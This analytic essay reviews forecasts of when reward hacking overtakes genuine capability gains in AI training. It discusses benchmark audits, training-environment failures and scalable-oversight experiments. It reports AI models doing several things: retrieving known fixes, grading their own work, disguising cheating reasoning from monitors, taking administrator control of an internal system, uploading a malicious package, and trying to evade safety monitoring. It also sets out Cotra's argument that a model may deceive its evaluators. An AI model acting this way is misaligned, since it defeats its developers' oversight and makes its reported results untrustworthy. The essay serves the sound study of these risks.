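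*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But an imperfect grader doesn't always produce a peak in quality. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes later theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Which curve occurs depends on whether the grader's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

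The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how much additional preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion.

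If the formula holds and a developer improves the grader with preference data alone, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants. A developer who tried to keep e constant this way would probably run out of human judgments. The formula does not cover graders that run code or check proofs.

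## The forecast that it has already happened in coding

The first forecast is about the present, so evidence from finished training runs can already support or weaken it. Jain's June 2026 post, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, comes closest to stating it outright. The post presents tests by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools and trains its own coding model. But those tests measure finished models, and a model can cheat often in a test even if honest solutions increased more than exploits did during its training. Anthropic has published more direct evidence about training and concludes more narrowly that problems were arriving faster than the company could fix them. The case for the forecast has to combine both sets of evidence, and its strength depends on which kind of crossover the forecaster means.

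### Anthropic's training environments

An environment consists of a task, the files and tools the model may use, and the grader that scores the result. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had begun writing these notes even on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Because of these habits, Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before resuming.

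Neither habit is as clearly an exploit as writing a program that looks up the expected answers, since a correct program can also contain a note to a reviewer. But the model picked up both within about three days of training, and one had already spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it.

Anthropic has been building tools to catch such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose hacking it detected only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during each run. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to judge each one the software flagged. During the month-long freeze in April, it rebuilt the software that runs the environments and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. It flagged over 10%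 of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, but the post does not break down the total by problem.

Counting flagged environments is different from counting hacked attempts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts take place in flagged environments, and all of them earn reward through an exploit. In the other environments, the model honestly solves half of the tasks and never uses an exploit. Out of 100 attempts, 10 earn reward through exploits and 45 through honest solutions, so exploits make up 18% of rewarded attempts. They would be the majority only if the honest success rate in the other environments were below about 11%.

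The true share could be lower, because some broken tasks offer no exploit and few models hack at every opportunity. It could also be higher. Anthropic says that some flawed environments escaped detection and that others stayed in training longer because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

A growing backlog of repairs doesn't imply a growing hacked share either. A developer might build 1,000 environments a month, 5% of them flawed, and repair 40, so its backlog grows by 10 a month. If it later builds 2,000 a month, 4% of them flawed, and repairs 60, the backlog grows by 20 a month even though a smaller share of the new environments is flawed. Anthropic's account fits this pattern at least in part, since the company says it was producing environments faster than ever.

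Any hacked share that a developer measured for itself could also be too low, because a developer can overlook an exploit for months. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extreme risks from AI, describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training. They first used it to exchange messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed early that July. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. The episode doesn't show how often exploits earned reward.

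### Training only on hackable environments

Anthropic also tested what might have happened without its repairs, by training a model only on the 80 environments it knew were hackable. This model attacked simulated outside systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Before this training, the same model did not behave nearly as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

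In the experiment, every environment was hackable, and training produced a model that goes to great lengths for a high score. Anthropic's ordinary runs included some of the same environments among many others, and the resulting models behaved much better. Exploitation may take over at a proportion of hackable environments somewhere between these two cases, but finding it would require several runs with different proportions.

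Anthropic believes its investment in monitoring and repair that spring is a major reason its production models behave better. The company has an interest in that explanation, and the comparison only partly supports it, because the production models differ from the experimental one in other ways. These include their alignment training, which Anthropic found can itself substantially reduce reward hacking.

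Poolside, another company that trains coding models, saw an unplanned spread of exploitation during a training run. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the SWE-Bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first in the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. No other benchmark showed the jump, and the team discovered that the model was finding the reference solutions, which were still in the benchmark's files.

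Exploitation does seem to have overtaken genuine improvement here within a single commercial run, at least for a weekend and on one benchmark. Without a corrected score, we can't tell whether the model's genuine ability rose, stalled or fell over the same period. After the leak was closed, the model searched for solutions elsewhere. When Adams and colleagues added an instruction against copying existing solutions, hacking became less common but did not stop. According to Rogero, when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents similarly tried to reach the same material in other ways.

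Other teams have struggled to produce any hacking. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models using repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings, but the models still hardly learned to hack unprompted. Frontier models are much larger and may well behave differently, but these results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on code always leads to exploitation within a practical amount of training.

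### What finished models do

Most of the high rates cited for this forecast come from evaluations of finished models. Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks are bugs that real software projects have since fixed, so a model with access to the internet or the project's later history can sometimes find the answer. The auditor could not see which attempts had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out.

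Jain counts retrieval as reward hacking, even though a retrieved fix does repair the bug. The score is supposed to measure whether a model can fix a bug that nobody has fixed before. If models also retrieved fixes during training, the reward would teach them to search for answers.

Jain then removed the later history and restricted internet access, and the score fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved the fixes for tasks worth about 55 of the original 87.1 points. If the restrictions had no other effect, it could have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

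In the earlier calculation's terms, the honest success rate h is 0.73, and the exploit rate e on the remaining tasks is about 0.52. The share of solvable tasks that the model exploits anyway, s, is about 0.56, which alone puts exploits in the majority. These figures depend on the set-up. Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, and that Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a fix that removed the later history.

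*Coding or Cheating?* shows how much the set-up can matter. It tested whether models look for existing answers even when there are none to find. The test environment had no internet access and no later project history, and the models could read the code but not change it. Eight models made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Nearly all the models searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled.

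The attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest tasks, which the paper identifies by how much a model's reward varied between repeated runs. Reward varies most when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The two tasks on which none of the eight models searched for an answer were among those with the least variation. The author selected high-variation tasks because they teach a model more. A developer who did the same when choosing training tasks would therefore favour those on which models are more likely to try to cheat.

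Claude Opus 4.8, which had retrieved most of its successful fixes in Jain's test, made almost no such attempts here. The two studies differed in their tasks, their instructions and the software around the model, and only Jain's standard test gave the model access to real answers. The rates differ so much between the studies that neither can be taken as a measure of the model's behaviour in training.

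*Coding or Cheating?* also counts attempts, not successes, so it provides no estimate of e. Its definition is broad enough to include some ordinary engineering, as the paper acknowledges for one task where inspecting the installed software was part of the job. The author attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers. If that is right, the evaluation would be indirect evidence that exploits earned reward in training. But the study did not test this explanation, and models could also have learned from human-written text that searching for an existing fix is a sensible way to solve programming problems.

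### Longer tasks and research tasks

METR has observed high rates of hacking since at least 2025. In its tests that year, which Rogero summarises, the rate was 80% both under the original prompt and when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. It was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. In tests from February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, another benchmark.

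METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that exploits matter most on the longest tasks. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Excluding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every otherwise usable run on those tasks.

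METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, and the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR judged from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so it did not take the 270-hour figure as a sign of a sudden leap in ability.

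The kind of task can matter more than the choice of model. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 research tasks and told them to reach a passing score, without inviting or forbidding exploits. The models hacked in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks, which could involve designing experiments, evaluating results and reporting them. The rate was 2.9% on tasks that asked for a specific product, such as a piece of working software. In one open-ended task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself.

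The low figure counts against a broad version of the forecast, because those tasks are closest to ordinary programming. The high figure suggests that exploits become much more common when a model also controls the evidence about its own success. In a sample of these runs, Huang and colleagues found that hacking first became visible at a median of 71% of the way through. This fits the observation in *Coding or Cheating?* that models try to solve a task honestly before looking for an answer.

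These studies involve no training, but they show how a model already behaves when the next training run begins. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that earlier systems found exploits by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how they are being evaluated and cheat on purpose. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A model that can work out an exploit does not have to find it by chance, so a rare exploit could earn its first reward sooner than its past frequency would suggest.

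### Graders that reject correct work

Coding graders accept exploits, and they also reject correct programs, which lowers the reward for honest work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Even if every other task were sound, that would be about 16% of the whole benchmark.

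OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew its support for it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the use of real software projects, which makes some tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions.

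Suppose a task asks for a new function but does not name it, and the hidden tests call it by the name used in the original project. A correct function with any other name fails, but a model that finds the project's own fix can copy the name and pass. The tests therefore reward retrieving the fix over solving the task honestly, even though both programs do the same thing.

These audits concern benchmarks, but *Coding or Cheating?* explains that developers build training environments in much the same way, by pairing past bug reports with the fixes that followed. Training environments therefore probably have some of the same faults, and Anthropic found broken tasks in its own.

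A moderate number of such tasks could greatly increase the hacked share. With the earlier illustrative values of h = 0.3 and e = 0.05, exploits make up about 10% of accepted responses. Suppose that the tests reject every correct solution on a fifth of tasks, and that the model exploits half of those. Honest solutions then earn reward on 24% of all tasks instead of 30%, while exploits rise from 3.5% to 12.8%. The hacked share rises to 35%, even though the model's ability and its behaviour on sound tasks haven't changed. GPT-5 passed more than half of the impossible software repairs in *ImpossibleBench*, so assuming that the model exploits half of the impossible tasks is not extreme.

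The benchmark's faults also cast doubt on its highest scores. If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, at least 17 of the 87.1 points that Opus 4.8 scored in Jain's standard test came from broken tasks. The model could have passed some of them honestly, for example by guessing what a vague description left out. In the sealed test, a score of 73.0% requires only 3 points from broken tasks. Retrieval may have been especially useful on these tasks, but the totals can't confirm it.

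### Honest gains under stricter checks

Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which draws its bugs from projects in several programming languages, show that newer models still do better than older ones when they cannot look up the answers. Exploitation has therefore not entirely replaced genuine improvement. The table gives the scores of three successive Claude Opus models at maximum effort.

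| Model | Standard test | Sealed test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |

The standard score rose by 14.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. About 6.0 of those points remained in the sealed test, and the other 8.9 depended on access that the sealed test removed. Jain's title is therefore defensible for this pair of models, because more of the apparent gain came from retrieval than from better problem-solving. But the sealed score rose with each release, by 4.4 points and then by 1.6, so problem-solving was still improving, though more slowly.

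Raising Opus 4.8 from its high effort setting to its maximum produced a similar split. The standard score rose by 8.1 points and the sealed score by only 2.8. Further training can't explain this, because the model was the same. The extra effort apparently gave it more opportunity to find existing answers.

The pattern did not always hold. At the highest setting tested, the difference was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5. Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often, with *ImpossibleBench* and *SpecBench* reporting opposite results.

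More recent releases weaken the claim that exploits have permanently overtaken honest work. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, passes without a confirmed exploit almost tripled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, although differences in access to answers may explain part of the change. METR also warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. A sealed test with reliable hidden tests would be less vulnerable to such evasion than an audit of the model's behaviour, because it would leave fewer ways to pass dishonestly.

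### Which crossover has happened

The evidence supports a growing hacked share for software repairs whose answers a model can look up. The share grew between successive Claude Opus models in Jain's tests, and almost certainly grew during the weekend of Poolside's training run. Neither case provides evidence that it must keep growing, and it fell sharply in the newest models that Luo and colleagues tested.

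Exploits have also made up the majority of successes, but only for particular models and tests. They accounted for most of Opus 4.8's successes in Jain's audit, and for most of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 passed in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. They may also have accounted for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes on METR's longest tasks. It is a much larger step to conclude that exploits were the majority across a whole production run. Anthropic's figure of over 10% would be compatible with a majority only if the model rarely succeeded elsewhere, or if the review missed many hackable environments.

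The case is weakest for reward hacking in the strict sense, where correctness falls as reward rises. Researchers, including Beigi and colleagues, have produced it in training runs with deliberately flawed graders. But commercial coding models' scores have continued to rise under stricter checks. Those checks compare finished models, so they would miss a temporary decline during training, especially if the developer returned to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February.

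The forecast is therefore most credible for long or very hard coding tasks where the model can access the answer, or where the tests reject honest solutions. On ordinary programming tasks with sound tests and no leaked answers, the published evidence suggests that genuine improvement outweighs grader exploitation.

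## The forecast that it comes when models outgrow their judges

In most of the coding cases, engineers who found an exploit could see at once what had gone wrong. The benchmark's files contained the answers, or a test demanded a function name that the task never gave. The second forecast puts the crossover later, when a person or an AI model acting as judge can examine a wrong response and still not see the fault. The argument for it has three premises:

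1. Today's exploits are mostly crude, so developers can recognise and fix them.
2. As models take on work that their judges cannot assess, the judges' errors become harder to find and repair.
3. A model that can predict its judge then earns more by satisfying the judge than by doing the task.

Early examples fit the first premise. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the person watching. A second camera angle would probably have shown that the claw wasn't holding the ball. Recent exploits are more elaborate, but most of those in Thaman's benchmark disappeared when he tightened the test environment. Crude exploits can also go unnoticed for months because nobody is looking, as happened at OpenAI. The second forecast concerns errors that people would miss even if they looked carefully.

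### What Christiano and Cotra predict about timing

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, contains an early version of the argument. It is about whole societies, so any forecast about training runs is only implied. Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, with the harder goals they stand for, such as preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can test a huge number of strategies against any measurable goal. A police force run this way might make people safer at first, but later hide its failures and suppress complaints.

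Christiano expects people to cope "for a while" by noticing such problems, improving the measures and adding restrictions. Eventually, he thinks, the repair work will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand it over to trial and error, which again selects for something easy to measure. He gives an order of events but no date, and he doubts there will be a distinct moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

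Christiano was a little more specific in comments under the essay, where he discussed AI systems that tamper with cameras and other sensors to make the world look better than it is. He thought that on most plausible paths to such tampering, a weaker AI could recognise early hints of it and penalise them. "Eventually this will break down, but it seems quite late," he wrote. He also said that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his essay describes a failure that he did not consider the likeliest result. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk scenarios were ones in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

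Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, applies the argument directly to training. She imagines a company that trains one powerful model with human feedback on many kinds of task. Wherever the evaluators believe something false and the model knows better, an honest answer gets less reward than the one they expect. A model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, for example, would have got more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible, and knowingly departs from what people want whenever that increases its reward.

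Fixes to training change how the model can gain from deceit, but they don't remove the incentive. If the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, the model still gains by finding out what they miss. Even to make honesty as well rewarded as deceit, the company would have to remove every training situation in which the model could see that deceit would be rewarded.

Cotra expects this behaviour to start when models understand their situation and plan more like smart humans than like small animals. She expects that soon after the company deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research, the evaluators will no longer be able to follow the work and will reward it on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Only then has the model outgrown its judges in all areas. The behaviour can start earlier because it requires only that the model know about some of their mistakes.

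In her 2022 post, Cotra gives dates only for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that causes an explosion in science and technology. She thought this could plausibly happen in 15 to 30 years, and put the chance of it happening within ten years at more than 5%. Her argument also depends on three assumptions: that companies race ahead, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce such a model, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts the first and third to make the argument clear and says she does not necessarily believe them.

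Her first stage may already have begun. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training progressed, and many recent models reason explicitly about how to pass a check. Yet people can still recognise most published exploits, so models seem to be learning to predict their judges before people become unable to judge the models' work.

### Recent statements from MIRI and Anthropic

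Rogero's September 2026 report for MIRI reviews mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. This evidence does little to weaken the second forecast, which depends on exploits becoming harder to recognise. Rogero finds that exploits have become more sophisticated, most recently in the form of coordinated cyberattacks. Published counts would also miss a rise in undetected exploits.

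Rogero also cites the Qwen team's view that hacking becomes more common as coding agents begin to exceed what verifiers can reliably check. That would place the start of this crossover in the present, at least for coding. He adds that checking solutions, more than writing them, may become the bottleneck. However, a verifier can be an ordinary test suite, and a programmer may easily see a fault that the tests miss, so exceeding the tests takes much less ability than exceeding everyone who could improve them.

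Some repairs make later errors harder to find. Developers can use an AI monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. According to Rogero, making the monitor's verdict part of the reward can teach the model to keep cheating but disguise its reasoning. Developers then lose evidence they had before the repair.

Anthropic comes closest to stating the second premise as a developer's own experience. In an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, it writes that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning become harder as models advance. It does not say how quickly they become harder or when its efforts would fall behind. More reviewers could clear its backlog of unvetted training environments but would not help with work that no reviewer understands.

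In one of the incidents, a model's account of its own work did mislead a judge. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, it missed this incident because the reasoning convinced it that no real harm was occurring. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. More advanced models therefore don't necessarily behave worse, although Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

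### Training that made people worse judges

The best-known experiment on the third premise used small models and people working under time pressure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates human approval, would teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

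Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it in two ways, either with a reward model that had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies or with one that had learned from people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments. They trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

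After training, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether a response came from before or after training. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table are a rough calculation from the published figures, in percentage points of all responses, assuming that correctness did not change at all. Each additional wrong response that people approve then adds a judging error, and each additional correct response they approve removes one.

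| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Approved wrong responses | Approved correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | +8 | +1 |
| Questions: evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | +11 | −5 |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | +14 | 0 |

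Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong responses, so the hacked share grew in all three cases. With the second reward, people judged the answers less accurately than chance. The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments with subtle flaws. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

These errors were also hard to find by other means. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activations to detect deception. It had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. A tool tested only on deception that researchers trained in on purpose may therefore fail on the kind that training produces by accident.

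The result supports the third premise better than the second. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were far from superhuman, and other people had already found the right answers by working without a time limit. Reading one of the passages at an ordinary pace would take about a quarter of an hour, five times as long as the evaluators had. Lack of time may have been their main handicap. Giving them more of it would be a simple fix and would presumably have removed many of the errors. The experiment shows what happens when training optimises against a judge who can't examine the work properly, whatever the reason.

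Later experiments replaced the human judges with AI. Li's comparison of coding agents found that judges accepted more failed changes from stronger agents, as the second premise predicts if nobody improves the judge. But in the experiment with medical answers and written criteria, undeserved credit rose about as much in the largest model as in the smallest. Training against a judge can inflate approval for models of any size, but there is weaker evidence that it does so more for larger models.

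### Overseeing a more capable model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of a capability gap more directly. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo is the chess system that turns wins and losses into a score. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

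1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between replies.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains from greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
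|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Only the overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Mostly the overseer | 9.4% |

Success falls further when the model under oversight is stronger still. The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Because every step must succeed, splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only when the overseer already has an advantage at the task. If overseers and opponents of equal general ability are evenly matched, and both ratings rise point for point with general ability, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point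 steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If overseers instead start with a 400-point advantage at the task, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two smaller steps both succeed 58% of the time.

The games support the second forecast less strongly than the low percentages suggest. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to coding, even the strongest attackers hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The 10% figure therefore seems to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the matches that the models played. More capable attackers did win more often, but only because more of their planted flaws worked. The share of working flaws that overseers missed stayed about the same as attackers became more capable.

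In Wargames, more capable opponents escaped hardly more often than weaker ones, so overseers must be losing mainly because the game is hard for them, whatever the capability gap. Engels and colleagues used existing models without training them against an overseer, so their results don't reflect the pressure that made people worse judges in the RLHF experiment.

### A separate crossover for each kind of task

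The games differed so much that models seem unlikely to outgrow all their judges at the same time. A model may outgrow its judges in one field years before another. In some fields it may never happen, because more ability stops helping beyond a certain point. Engels and colleagues showed this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and the first to say 21 wins. Once models had found the optimal strategy, further general ability did not improve their play. Likewise, no model can outgrow a judge that already checks a task perfectly.

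This forecast depends on whether judges can check a model's work, which is only partly a matter of whether the work is beyond human ability. Some superhuman answers are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be beyond any person, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result. A judge can also time a program to confirm that it runs faster than any human-written one, although this doesn't show that the program is correct. Advice about a company's strategy for the next 20 years, however, may be hard to judge even if a person of ordinary ability wrote it.

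Separate crossovers would make the overall hacked share rise in stages. Suppose a developer trains on four equally large kinds of task, and the model honestly solves 30% of each. While a judge can keep up with the model, the model finds an undetected exploit on 5% of the tasks it cannot solve. Once the model outgrows the judge, that rate jumps to 80%. These are the first and last exploit rates in the earlier illustration of doubling.

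| Kinds of task on which the model has outgrown its judge | Hacked share over all four |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 36% |
| Two | 50% |
| Three | 59% |
| Four | 65% |

The first crossover has the largest effect, because the model suddenly earns reward on 86% of those tasks instead of about a third. A developer could bring the share back to 10% by removing that kind of task from training. But the developer would have to know which tasks the model exploits, and the second premise implies that they may not, because the tasks with an outgrown judge would look like the ones on which training had worked best.

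Judges can improve as well. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people could consult an unreliable AI assistant on difficult tasks. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it. A judge also may not need to match the model's general ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have several times improved a strong language model with feedback from small, specialised verifiers. The third forecast concerns whether such help, through debate, formal proof or audits, can keep pace with the models.

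Forecasters also disagree about how long a partial crossover would last. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that intermediate situations are unstable. If people still have reasonably trustworthy AI, they will use it to build better AI and reverse the damage. If they can no longer reverse it, the situation will worsen until they lose nearly all control. Applied to training, this suggests that early crossovers matter most in the tasks that produce the next judges. A model that has learned to please reviewers of AI judges could weaken the checks on everything else, whereas pleasing reviewers of marketing copy does limited damage elsewhere.

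### Which errors are worth exploiting

A judge can often be wrong without affecting training if the model never produces the responses that the judge would wrongly accept. This is roughly what happened when Lyu and colleagues left out their preparatory examples. The third premise therefore requires a model that can find the judge's errors. Cotra's model can do this without relying on luck, because it can use its knowledge of the evaluators to work out which answers they will like.

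Exploiting the grader's errors must also earn more reward than answering correctly, and under a pass-or-fail grader it usually doesn't on tasks the model already solves. This difficulty doesn't arise in Cotra's argument because her evaluators penalise some correct answers, much as faulty coding tests reject correct programs. Suppose a model knows the answer to every question, but its judge is wrong about 3% of them and rejects any answer that differs from its own. The model would earn reward on 97% of the questions if it answered honestly, and on all of them if it always gave the answer the judge expects.

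In this example, playing the training game is the best strategy, yet the hacked share is only 3%. Switching from honesty to this strategy raises reward and lowers correctness, so it is reward hacking in the strict sense. Exploits would become the majority only if the judge were wrong about more than half of the questions. The point where playing the training game becomes the best strategy and the point where exploits become the majority may be many model generations apart, though someone could cite either as evidence that models have outgrown their judges. Cotra's argument predicts the first much more directly than the second, because she expects her model to perform well on its training tasks and deceive people when that earns more reward.

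Training may not find the strategy that gets the most reward. Christiano argues that because training changes a model gradually, the model might settle into roughly the intended behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to gain any reward by deception. Cotra considers similar arguments that honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy and finds them unconvincing. She thinks it is risky to rely on a training method that is powerful enough to transform science to still produce honest models when deceit predictably gets more reward. The earlier softmax result partly supports Christiano's point, since the more common kind of accepted response tends to gain probability. But that result assumes equal rewards for accepted responses, and a judge with false beliefs does not give them.

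### Rising error without saturation

The second forecast requires the grader's error to rise, but it doesn't require honest improvement to stop. Suppose the honest success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 between two model generations, while the exploit rate on unsolved tasks rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The hacked share then rises from 10% to 23%, even though the model honestly solves a third more tasks. If the exploit rate had stayed at 0.05, the same honest progress would have lowered the hacked share.

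Continued honest progress can delay the point at which exploits become the majority, or prevent it. The table starts from the same values, doubles the exploit rate each generation until it reaches 100%, and varies how fast the odds of honest success grow. As in the earlier illustration, the model exploits only tasks it cannot solve.

| Growth in the odds of honest success, per generation | Generations until exploits are the majority |
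|---|---|
| None (saturation) | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 25% | Never |

With growth of 25%, the model honestly solves more than half of the tasks before exploits can catch up. Saturation brings the date forward by removing that growth. Without saturation, a forecaster who expects judges to fail must also expect either that they will fail faster than models make honest progress, or that models will exploit tasks they could have solved.

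When models saturate their training tasks, developers usually bring in harder ones, which can hasten the crossover further, especially if they are also harder to judge. A developer can limit this effect by picking harder tasks that are still easy to check reliably, such as factoring a larger number.

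## The forecast that it never comes if checking keeps up

The third forecast is that exploits never overtake honest work if checking improves as fast as the models do. Someone can accept this and still doubt that checking will improve that fast, since few tasks are as easy to check as factoring.

### How good the checking has to be

Checking can keep up without stopping every exploit. Within a training run, the hacked share q only has to stay below the level at which training starts to favour exploits. The growth condition derived by Moya and colleagues can be rearranged to give that level:

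q = −(sH − sG)·(sG − sN) / |sH − sG|²

Here sG, sH and sN are the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the probability of correct responses, exploits and rejected responses. When the hacked share is below this level, training itself shrinks it. The level is 50% in the softmax example, and it started at 25% or 75% in two versions of the simulation that differed only in their rejected responses. It shifts as the model learns and can be negative, in which case even the rarest exploit gains. Therefore, no single hacked share is safe in every run.

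The hacked share stays constant from one model generation to the next if the exploit rate e changes by the same factor as the odds of honest success. Suppose harder tasks cut the honest success rate from 0.3 to 0.15. To keep the hacked share at 10%, e has to fall from 5% to about 2%. If the new model also attempts exploits twice as often, the share of exploits the grader misses has to fall to about a fifth of what it was. The forecast that exploits never become the majority would hold with much weaker checking. At an honest success rate of 0.3, exploits wouldn't become the majority until e passed 43%.

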